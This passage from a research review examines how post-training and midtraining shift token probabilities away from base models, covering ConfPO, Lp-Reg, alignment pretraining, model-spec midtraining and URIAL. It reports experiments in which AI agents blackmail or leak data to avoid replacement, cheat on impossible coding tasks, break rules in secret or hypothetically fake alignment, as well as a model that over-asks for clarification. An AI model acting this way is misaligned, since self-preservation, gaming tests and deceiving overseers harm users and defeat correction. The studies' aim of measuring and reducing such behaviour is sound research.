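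To test the result, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF for helpfulness, its reward model, and the version of the model before RLHF. They drew two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. (Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled.) They then resampled these answers into large batches. Across batches, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93. Batches from higher temperatures had lower log-probabilities and higher rewards.

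Single answers showed the opposite pattern. More probable answers tended to be better, with a rank correlation of +0.38 between log-probability and reward. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship between individuals reverses between group averages. For example, answers at a low temperature might average −100 nats and a reward of 1.0, while answers at a high temperature average −120 nats and a reward of 1.2. Within each group, the better answers can still be the more probable ones. Swapping in rarer words doesn't improve an answer, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

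The theorem supports the second view less than it first appears to. It follows from the formula alone, whatever the reward measures, so a reward for bad spelling would produce the same trade-off. Averages over such large batches also hardly vary at any one sampling setting, so most of the spread in the experiment must have come from changing the settings. Longer answers also have lower log-probabilities, even if every word in them is ordinary. Tan and colleagues do establish that successfully optimizing a reward should lower average probability under the unaligned model, so such a fall is not a sign of failed alignment.

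### Training on the tokens a model is unsure of

A more direct test of whether unlikely tokens matter is to train on them alone. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) did this with preference optimization. It started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen reference model and compares answers by their average log-probability per token. Its one change was to train only on the tokens in each answer whose probability is at or below the answer's average.

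In one ConfPO example, the prompt asks the model to sort five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the new list. The rejected answer ends with 1 instead of 99. The model had low confidence in that "1", the token that makes the answer wrong. The number 22 takes two tokens, and the model may be uncertain about the first 2, but the second is easy to predict, so ConfPO skips it.

Yoon and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. A language model judges the answers in both tests. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

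| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (SimPO → ConfPO) | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (SimPO → ConfPO) | Arena-Hard win rate (SimPO → ConfPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base after SFT | 27.1% → 28.9% | 23.4% → 26.7% | 13.8% → 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 37.0% → 39.1% | 37.3% → 38.4% | 21.0% → 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Base after SFT | 27.0% → 28.3% | 25.7% → 32.7% | 21.1% → 23.8% |
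| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 48.8% → 49.1% | 44.4% → 45.0% | 32.6% → 32.8% |

The gains on Llama-3-8B Instruct are too small to be much evidence, but the other results all favour ConfPO. The controls are more persuasive. Training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens did worse than training on all of them, with length-controlled win rates of 23.3% for Mistral and 24.0% for Llama, both starting from the SFT models. Training only on the high-confidence tokens brought no improvement or made the model slightly worse, even though the model learned to separate preferred from rejected answers on those tokens. ConfPO's selection rule also improved ordinary DPO, from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, ConfPO models scored higher than SimPO models.

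But "low confidence" is a much weaker condition here than "unlikely under the base model". The probabilities come from the model being trained, which had already been through SFT even in the two cases labelled Base in the table. The cut-off is also generous. If the tokens in an answer have an average probability of 0.7, a token at 0.6 counts as low-confidence. ConfPO kept about 40% of all tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49% at the end, while a tail below 0.01 would contain far fewer. It also trains on rejected answers, so part of its effect comes from making uncertain tokens in those answers less likely. The experiment shows that preferences are mostly decided at tokens where the model is less certain, but not that good answers need tokens from the far tail.

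### Reasoning sparks

Evidence about rarer tokens comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "but", "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" in solutions to maths problems. These words often start a new line of reasoning, and Huang and colleagues call them *reasoning sparks* when they have low probability. Base models produce many reasoning sparks, but standard RLVR training suppresses them.

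The standard method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws a group of answers to each problem, here eight. It raises the probability of every token in an answer that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of every token in an answer that scored below it. Huang and colleagues found sparks far more often in the low-scoring answers, so GRPO kept making them less likely, whether or not they had caused the failure. After this training, the model still wrote "wait", but mostly in places where it was already nearly certain to write it, so the word no longer opened up an alternative. Accuracy then levelled off and eventually collapsed.

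Their remedy, Lp-Reg (low-probability regularization), protects some rare tokens from this pressure. At each position, it discards as noise every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.012, so "wait" at 0.02 survives and "cost" at 0.001 does not. A penalty then applies to each token the model wrote that was among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the training batch, survived the noise filter, and belonged to an answer that scored below average. The penalty is the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model's own, which grows steeply as the model's probability for a surviving token approaches zero.

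The filter is based on the idea that sparks are rare, but less rare than irrelevant words. Huang and colleagues compared a set of exploratory words with a set of irrelevant ones, such as "cost" and "fine", among candidates with a probability below 0.1, and found that the exploratory words had a higher average probability throughout training. They acknowledge that no threshold separates the two perfectly, and in one of their worked examples the filter discards harmless words such as "also" and "that".

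They trained two Qwen base models and reported each method's best average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. All the figures below are for on-policy training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.56% | 57.43% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.32% | 50.40% |
| GRPO on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy | 50.73% | 57.51% |
| Lp-Reg | 52.54% | 60.17% |

Lp-Reg had the best average on both models, but on the larger one it led the best competing off-policy method, which reached 51.49%, by only about one percentage point. It also kept the larger model improving over 3,000 training steps. When the researchers applied the same protection to the highest-entropy tokens instead of the rarest ones, accuracy didn't improve. Many of those tokens were formatting symbols and routine terms such as "times".

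### Most of the tail is noise

One objection is that most tokens the base model considers unlikely are poor continuations. Noise can also enter the training data more easily than the individual probabilities suggest. If 100,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the sampler will pick one of them 10% of the time. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) attributes short bursts of gibberish in a reasoning model's output to this effect. At those points, the three most likely tokens typically had about 70% of the probability, and much of the rest was spread thinly over the tail. Because the model often recovered and reached the right answer, training was likely to reward the gibberish too.

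Huang and colleagues tested an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely and so favours unlikely tokens without choosing among them. The bonus made irrelevant tokens more common and didn't bring back the low-probability sparks, and accuracy fell by 7 points on the smaller model and 25 on the larger. Training also collapsed when they removed the noise filter from Lp-Reg. So the objection is right about low-probability tokens as a whole. But Lp-Reg beat plain GRPO by protecting a small part of the low-probability range, so the tokens there can't all be worthless.

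Other findings about rare tokens conflict, which would make sense if some of these tokens are useful and others are useless. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that rare tokens have too much influence on training. But *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that leaving low-probability tokens out of training makes the results worse.

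### Telling useful rare tokens from useless ones

For the second view to guide training, developers need a way to tell which rare tokens deserve a lift. Probability alone is a poor guide. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, point out that an unlikely token may be a reasonable experiment where the model is unsure, but is more probably a mistake where the model is confident. Their method, TACO, flags a token when

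> probability of the token < 0.01 × exp(−entropy at that position)

The threshold is about 0.009 at a confident position with an entropy of 0.1 nats, and about 0.0002 at an uncertain position with an entropy of 4 nats. A token with a probability of 0.001 is therefore suspicious at the confident position but acceptable at the uncertain one. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) similarly compares a token's log-probability with the average for its position.

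When a flagged token appears in a successful answer, TACO removes up to 90% of the token's credit. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 31.7% accuracy over eight maths and science benchmarks. A version that flagged tokens by probability alone reached 29.8%, and one that reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens reached 27.0%. Removing all the credit from flagged tokens gave 29.1%, which suggests that some of them are worth learning from. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) had proposed giving rare spurious tokens no credit at all, and TACO beat that method by 2.5 percentage points in Lou and colleagues' main comparison on the same model.

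Some useful tokens are so rare that these filters would discard them. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to grade-school maths problems. The top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653, and the 20th-ranked token had one of 0.000013. The model almost never began a solution with "Convert" or "Initially", for example. When the researchers forced it to start with the 20th-ranked token and then continue normally, it solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the top-ranked token. Going by those averages, Lp-Reg's cut-off would be about 0.013, which is 1,000 times the 20th-ranked token's probability.

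In this case rank was a better guide than probability, since 20th is still near the top of a vocabulary with many thousands of tokens. Kim and No applied this in training by sampling first tokens uniformly from the model's top candidates. With GRPO, the same Qwen model's average score on four harder benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 43.8%, although two of the four have only 30 problems each. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, which can make a model favour one opening for no good reason. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, the probabilities were less lopsided and accuracy did fall as rank got worse. Low likelihood under a base model may therefore be better evidence against an opening than low likelihood under a chat model.

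All these methods also had an automatic check on the final answer, and the rare tokens they dealt with were steps towards that answer. Refusals and admissions of ignorance are harder. A base model may give "I can't help with that" the same very low probability after a request for a bomb recipe as after a request for a bread recipe, but only the first refusal is good behaviour. No filter based on rarity can separate the two, so the people who write the demonstrations, compare the answers or design the reward have to supply the distinction.

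## The view that the base model should be changed first

Developers have to teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe but not one for a bread recipe, and they can do this before post-training as well as during it. They can add documents to the base model's training data that show how a good AI system behaves or explain why it should behave that way. If this works, good behaviour is already likely when post-training begins, and little of it has to depend on tokens the base model considers unlikely.

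Changing the base model first mainly helps with sampling. A trainer who draws 16 answers to a prompt will almost never see a behaviour whose probability is 0.0001, but has a 97% chance of seeing one whose probability is 0.2. As with a lift during SFT, though, the final model is just as far from the original base model. This approach is therefore an improvement only if networks learn good behaviour better, or more durably, from documents than from demonstrations and rewards.

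### The alignment prior

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) defines the *alignment prior* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A base model predicting what an AI assistant does next may therefore predict deceit, an effect known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

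To test this, they trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that still uses documents rather than conversations. The four differed only in what they read about AI:

- The plain model read the web text as it was.
- The filtered model read text from which a keyword blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data.
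- The misalignment model read the plain text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems chose a harmful action.
- The alignment model read the plain text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems chose the good action, often after considering the harmful one.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots. The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its own successor and can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written thousands of matching documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on textbook chapters.

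They then gave every model the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. They also trained versions with the aligned documents included only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. They tested the post-trained models without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

| Model | Article questions, base | Textbook questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, post-trained |
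|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned documents in an extra final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the alignment model hadn't just memorized answers. But those questions were still similar to the training documents, since the same AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. Misaligned choices fell far less when Tice and colleagues instead used documents less similar to the test, which were public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion.

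Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. This helps developers, because it would be hard to filter every story about an AI betraying people out of a web-sized corpus.

### A good start is a poor forecast

After post-training, the alignment model still made misaligned choices less often than the plain model, at 13% against 35%. A system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered these rates to 9% and 34%. So the effect of the documents lasted through this post-training, which did not match it on its own.

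The base models' scores, however, predicted the final ones badly. The model that read aligned documents only during midtraining went from 6% to 24%, and so kept only about half of the benefit of reading them throughout. The extra final stage kept about nine tenths of it with a similar number of synthetic tokens, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Stranger still, the model that read misaligned documents throughout had the worst score before post-training and then overtook the plain model. (Misaligned documents added only late in training did leave the post-trained model worse, at about 45%.)

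Tice and colleagues attribute the increases after post-training to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, and the post-training safety data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and requests for dangerous information. They may be right, but their explanation makes the alignment prior less useful for planning. If post-training mainly selected from what the base model already found likely, the best base model should have become the best assistant.

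Average scores on seven capability benchmarks also fell, from 49% for the plain model to 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with either late version. The largest losses were on two tests of everyday and scientific reasoning, where the model with aligned documents throughout dropped 11 points on each. Each model had only one training run, so some of this may be chance.

A comparison with OLMo 3 7B, an outside model whose developers supplied the post-training recipe, also tempers the result. OLMo made misaligned choices on 15% of the article questions without being trained on any of these documents. It had much stronger general training, including a reinforcement learning stage that Tice and colleagues left out. Ordinary improvements in training can evidently bring a model of this size close to the alignment model's 13%.

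Tice and colleagues suggest another benefit that they didn't test. A model might pick up an unintended goal early in post-training, then pretend to be aligned so that further training doesn't change that goal. If the model started close to the intended values, such a goal would be less likely to form.

### Teaching the reasons first

The documents in that experiment mostly show what good AI systems do. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that also explain why. A *model spec* is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The developer first trains the model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its spec, then uses SFT on conversations that follow the spec.

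The simplest experiment used two specs that recommended the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. In one spec the reason was affordability, and in the other it was association with America. Two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model were each trained on documents about a different spec, and then both were trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

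This differs somewhat from making good behaviour likely in advance. The cheese conversations fit both explanations equally well, just as polite answers fitted both hypotheses in Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitators. In such cases, which explanation the model favours depends on their prior probabilities, which the documents set here. Midtraining could therefore improve behaviour by changing what a model infers from its demonstrations, even if the behaviour stays unlikely until the model is trained on them.

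The effect is less reliable than the original experiment suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They checked whether the combined effect of documents and conversations was larger than the sum of their separate effects, as it should be if the documents shape what the model learns from the conversations. It was clearly larger in six of twelve comparisons and marginally larger in a seventh. Llama showed this for America but not for affordability, and Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse.

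Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which an AI agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The comparison method, based on *deliberative alignment*, omitted the documents and used only conversations that included written reasoning about the spec.

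| Model | Harmful actions before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues reran the test on the released models, the two methods scored 48% and 3% on Qwen2.5, but 14% and 11% on Qwen3. The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 and perhaps a small one to Qwen3. Both models had also been through post-training before they were trained on the documents. The agentic experiment is good evidence that documents about reasons can help, but it doesn't test whether they have to come first.

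Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given level of safety. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough conversations containing reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. Enough fine-tuning may make the documents unnecessary, or the test may have been too easy to reveal what they add, since scores near zero leave little room for a difference.

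The content of the spec mattered too. Models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to excuse a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they added explanations of the values behind the rules.

### A negative result on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to reproduce the effect in a training process closer to a commercial one. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released in 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning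 questions. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the copies were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

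On seven tests of chat behaviour, the earlier ranking mostly disappeared. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On the other five, they were about equal, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly. Scores on most of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, although nothing in that training concerned safety.

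OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make the subject of AI misbehaviour more salient, which then helps the model learn good conduct later. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that including documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining led to a better assistant than including no documents. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea of an alignment prior, because if documents work by shaping what the model expects of AI systems, stories of treacherous ones should do harm.

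### Which disagreements are real

The three studies appear to contradict one another, but they hardly ever tested the same thing.

| | Tice and colleagues | Li and colleagues, agentic test | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | AI systems choosing the good action | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Tice and colleagues' documents |
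| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | 41 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Training afterwards | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT on conversations that follow the spec | SFT and RLVR, with no safety data |
| Tests | Questions with two options | An email agent facing replacement | Two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

Tice and colleagues' results are in the same direction as OpenAI's where their tests overlap. Tice and colleagues never tested open-ended chat or agents, so OpenAI's null results there limit the scope of Tice and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict it. The amount of text can't explain much of the difference between studies on its own, because Li and colleagues got their large effect with about an eighth of OpenAI's tokens.

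OpenAI's results probably differ from Li and colleagues' because of the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and conversations together worked much better than either alone. OpenAI trained its model on documents and then on mathematics and code, with no demonstrations of aligned behaviour for the documents to explain. OpenAI's aligned documents did help on blackmail, the chat test closest to Li and colleagues' email agent.

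The remaining disagreement is about whether documents improve conduct without matching demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. Researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, trained on stories of AI systems behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have). With only generic chat training afterwards, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments on a small Claude model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents' effect may well last when the rewards favour the same conduct, but may fade when the rewards are unrelated to it. No study has yet varied the rewards while keeping the model and documents the same.

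The two groups that tried fiction also got different results. Stories did little to improve Tice and colleagues' models, but they reduced Claude's misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's stories described how the character reasoned and handled difficult feelings, and its models were far more capable, so either difference could explain the results.

Kutasov and colleagues also provide evidence that documents aren't the only way to teach reasons. In conversations totalling 3 million tokens, Claude advised people who faced an ethical dilemma. Training an already post-trained Claude model on these conversations cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to around 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The advice conversations are a form of ordinary post-training, and they worked without any change to the base model.

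### Knowing the traits and showing them

A June 2026 study from Google DeepMind tried both approaches on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team wrote a short list of good traits and used it to generate two kinds of training data. The first was documents, such as forum threads and emails, describing a Gemini with these traits. The second was conversations in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list.

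The tests used situations unlike the training conversations, such as a role-play in which a client tries over many turns to get an AI therapist to confirm a delusion. The conversations improved behaviour on all four alignment tests. The documents helped on most, and often added to the effect of the conversations. The documents are therefore a useful supplement to the conversations, which are more reliable.

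Midtraining also taught the model to name the desired traits when asked well before it taught the model to show them in conversation. The team spent weeks getting no benefit from midtraining and often saw severe losses of capability. They suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one helped, because training on documents can damage chat skills the model already has. That would be a practical reason to change the base model first, though they didn't test it separately.

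Training on conversations also had side effects. When the model was first taught to ask for clarification of vague requests, it learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they made asking for clarification far too common. The Google DeepMind team notes that documents can teach the model what an aligned answer is like without also teaching it such habits of format.

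### A few examples against millions of tokens

If documents give a model a firm disposition, a few contrary examples shouldn't undo it. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which sets rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and was then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. In a repeat of the fine-tuning, 164 of the examples (2%) were replaced with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In ordinary chat it still described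 and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The effect was also weaker under reinforcement learning. In a test that used a different model and left out the unambiguous examples, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that documents have less influence when later rewards don't depend on that influence.

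A dispatcher that has seen only 164 informative examples has good reason to follow them, since the other 8,028 don't show which motive is right. This makes the reversal less surprising than the token ratio suggests. Most conditions also had only one training run, and a preference for cheap crews is not a deep moral failing. But real post-training data contain mistakes and mixed incentives, and a 2% error rate is plausible.

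Baines and colleagues got a milder result when they added opposing examples to Li and colleagues' agentic experiment. Reversing 2% of the conversations raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% when it had been trained on the documents. Without that training, the rate was 65%. The documents still helped, but much less than they did with clean data.

Results also vary with the training setup in ways nobody can yet predict. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models that bad behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. This reduced the spread of bad behaviour in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family.

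### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports the base probability of the tokens in an aligned answer. Tice and colleagues came closest because they tested base models directly, but their models only had to pick a letter. The plain model already picked the aligned letter 55% of the time, so the experiment mostly strengthened a likely choice. The other studies scored models' behaviour after further training.

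It is therefore unknown whether midtraining on the documents moves aligned behaviour out of the tail of the base model's distribution. Suppose the finished email agent writes "I won't use this information against him". Midtraining may have raised the probability of that sentence's decisive tokens from one in 10,000 to one in five, as this view predicts. Or it may have left them almost as unlikely as before but made it easier for later training on conversations to raise their probability, which would also fit the cheese experiment. Researchers could find out by taking aligned answers from the finished model and computing each token's probability under the base model before and after midtraining, given the same preceding text.

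## How often aligned models choose tokens the base model found unlikely

Researchers have already made this kind of measurement on models that went through ordinary post-training. It takes four steps:

1. Give the trained model a prompt and record its answer.
2. Give the base model the same prompt, followed by the answer up to some position.
3. Look up the rank and probability that the base model gives to the token the trained model wrote next.
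4. Do this for every position in the answer.

Suppose the trained model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Paris." The base model might rank "The" eighth, because it gives more probability to continuing with another quiz question, and then rank each remaining token first. One of the seven tokens would count as unlikely.

### Chat training mostly changes openings and cautions

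In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took aligned models' answers to 1,000 prompts, 200 of them meant to elicit harmful replies, and checked how the base model ranked each token. The aligned models always chose their most probable token. They called a token *unshifted* if the base model ranked it first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower.

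For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7% that Lin and colleagues report across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2's chat version was trained with RLHF, while the other two trained models had only SFT.

Most of the shifted tokens were words of style or caution, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's size were unshifted. The shifts also faded quickly. After about the first five tokens of an answer, the trained model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model gave that choice a probability close to 1.

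Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Hello" is a matter of style, but "cannot" can change the content of a response. If the base model would have started listing instructions for a burglary at that point, that one shifted token determines whether the user gets them.

A shifted token also isn't necessarily in the tail, since the fourth-ranked token can have a probability of almost 0.25. The 5 to 7% figure therefore measures how often chat training changed the order of the candidates, but not how often the chosen token had a very low probability under the base model.

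### What three examples can do without training

If the base model already has the knowledge, a good prompt might be enough to supply the style. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens called URIAL. It contains a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with example answers in a chatbot's friendly, well-organized style. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathizes, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond.

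GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 harmful prompts for safety.

| Model and prompt | Average of all six scores | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, question in a simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples in a plain style | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
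| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.67 | 5.00 |

These models are old, but the comparison between prompts is still relevant. When given a harmful request with no instructions or examples, Llama-2-7B seldom answered safely. The same network answered safely most of the time after 1,011 tokens of instructions and examples, and almost always when the prompt had eight examples, including an additional safety example. Its low probability of refusing was therefore due to the lack of instructions and examples, as supporters of selection would expect.

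The result is limited because most of the harmful prompts were presumably easy to recognize, given how well a 7-billion-parameter model did on them with so little help. Lin and colleagues also say that URIAL may not be able to replace training in areas such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### Most shifts happen where the base model is unsure

A trained model can choose a token the base model ranked low either where the base model had no clear top choice or where it was nearly certain of another token. The second case requires a much larger increase in the chosen token's probability. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *NUDGING* that most shifted tokens occur where the base model is uncertain. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B on the chat version's answers to grade-school maths problems. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1,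 the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these positions included over 80% of the shifted tokens.

They turned this into a way of aligning a large base model without training it. The base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller trained model then writes one word, and the base model carries on. In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model has to work out how many are not. Llama-2-70B alone answered 21. When a smaller chat model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and reached the right answer, 17.

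The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens.

| Model family | Large base model | Small trained model | Large trained model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

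Some of this improvement is easy to get, because a base model given only an instruction often fails to answer it at all. That explanation is less convincing for a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model scored 6.7% on this task and the small trained model 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%, more than the large trained model's 82.0%. The small model could evidently produce an approach that the large base model was able to carry out once it had started.

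Fei and colleagues also used Lin and colleagues' prompts, which are closer to what people mean by alignment. GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the large trained ones, including on safety.

If the base model gives its own top token a probability of 0.15 and the trained model's top token a probability of 0.04, training has made a fairly small change. Many shifted tokens in chat answers are probably like this, so they are not in the far tail of the base model's distribution.

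### What reinforcement learning on mathematics changes

*Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measured probabilities as well as ranks. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a loose limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. Each model answered every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. The base model averaged about 8% correct, SimpleRL 25.5% and DAPO 44.8%.

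To compare the models at each position, the team used the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

> JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(trained ‖ M)

where M is the average of the two distributions. It is zero when the models agree exactly and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The team called a position divergent if the value was above 0.1. With only two possible tokens, training that raises one of them from 0.28 to 0.72 produces a divergence of about 0.1.

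The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in DAPO's answers and over 98% in SimpleRL's. The team calculated these values after discarding the least likely tokens, which together had up to 30% of the probability, so changes confined to those tokens wouldn't show up. But the pattern was much the same when they estimated the full distributions. It also held for a Mistral model and for a smaller Qwen model with longer training.

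Even at the divergent positions, the trained models mostly picked from the base model's leading candidates. About 30% of their top choices were also the base model's top choice, and over 80% of DAPO's and over 90% of SimpleRL's were among the base model's top three. The base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of DAPO's top choices and almost none of SimpleRL's.

Fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions were divergent, so tail tokens were its top choice at less than 1% of all positions. In a 3,000-token answer, this would happen at about 25 positions at most.

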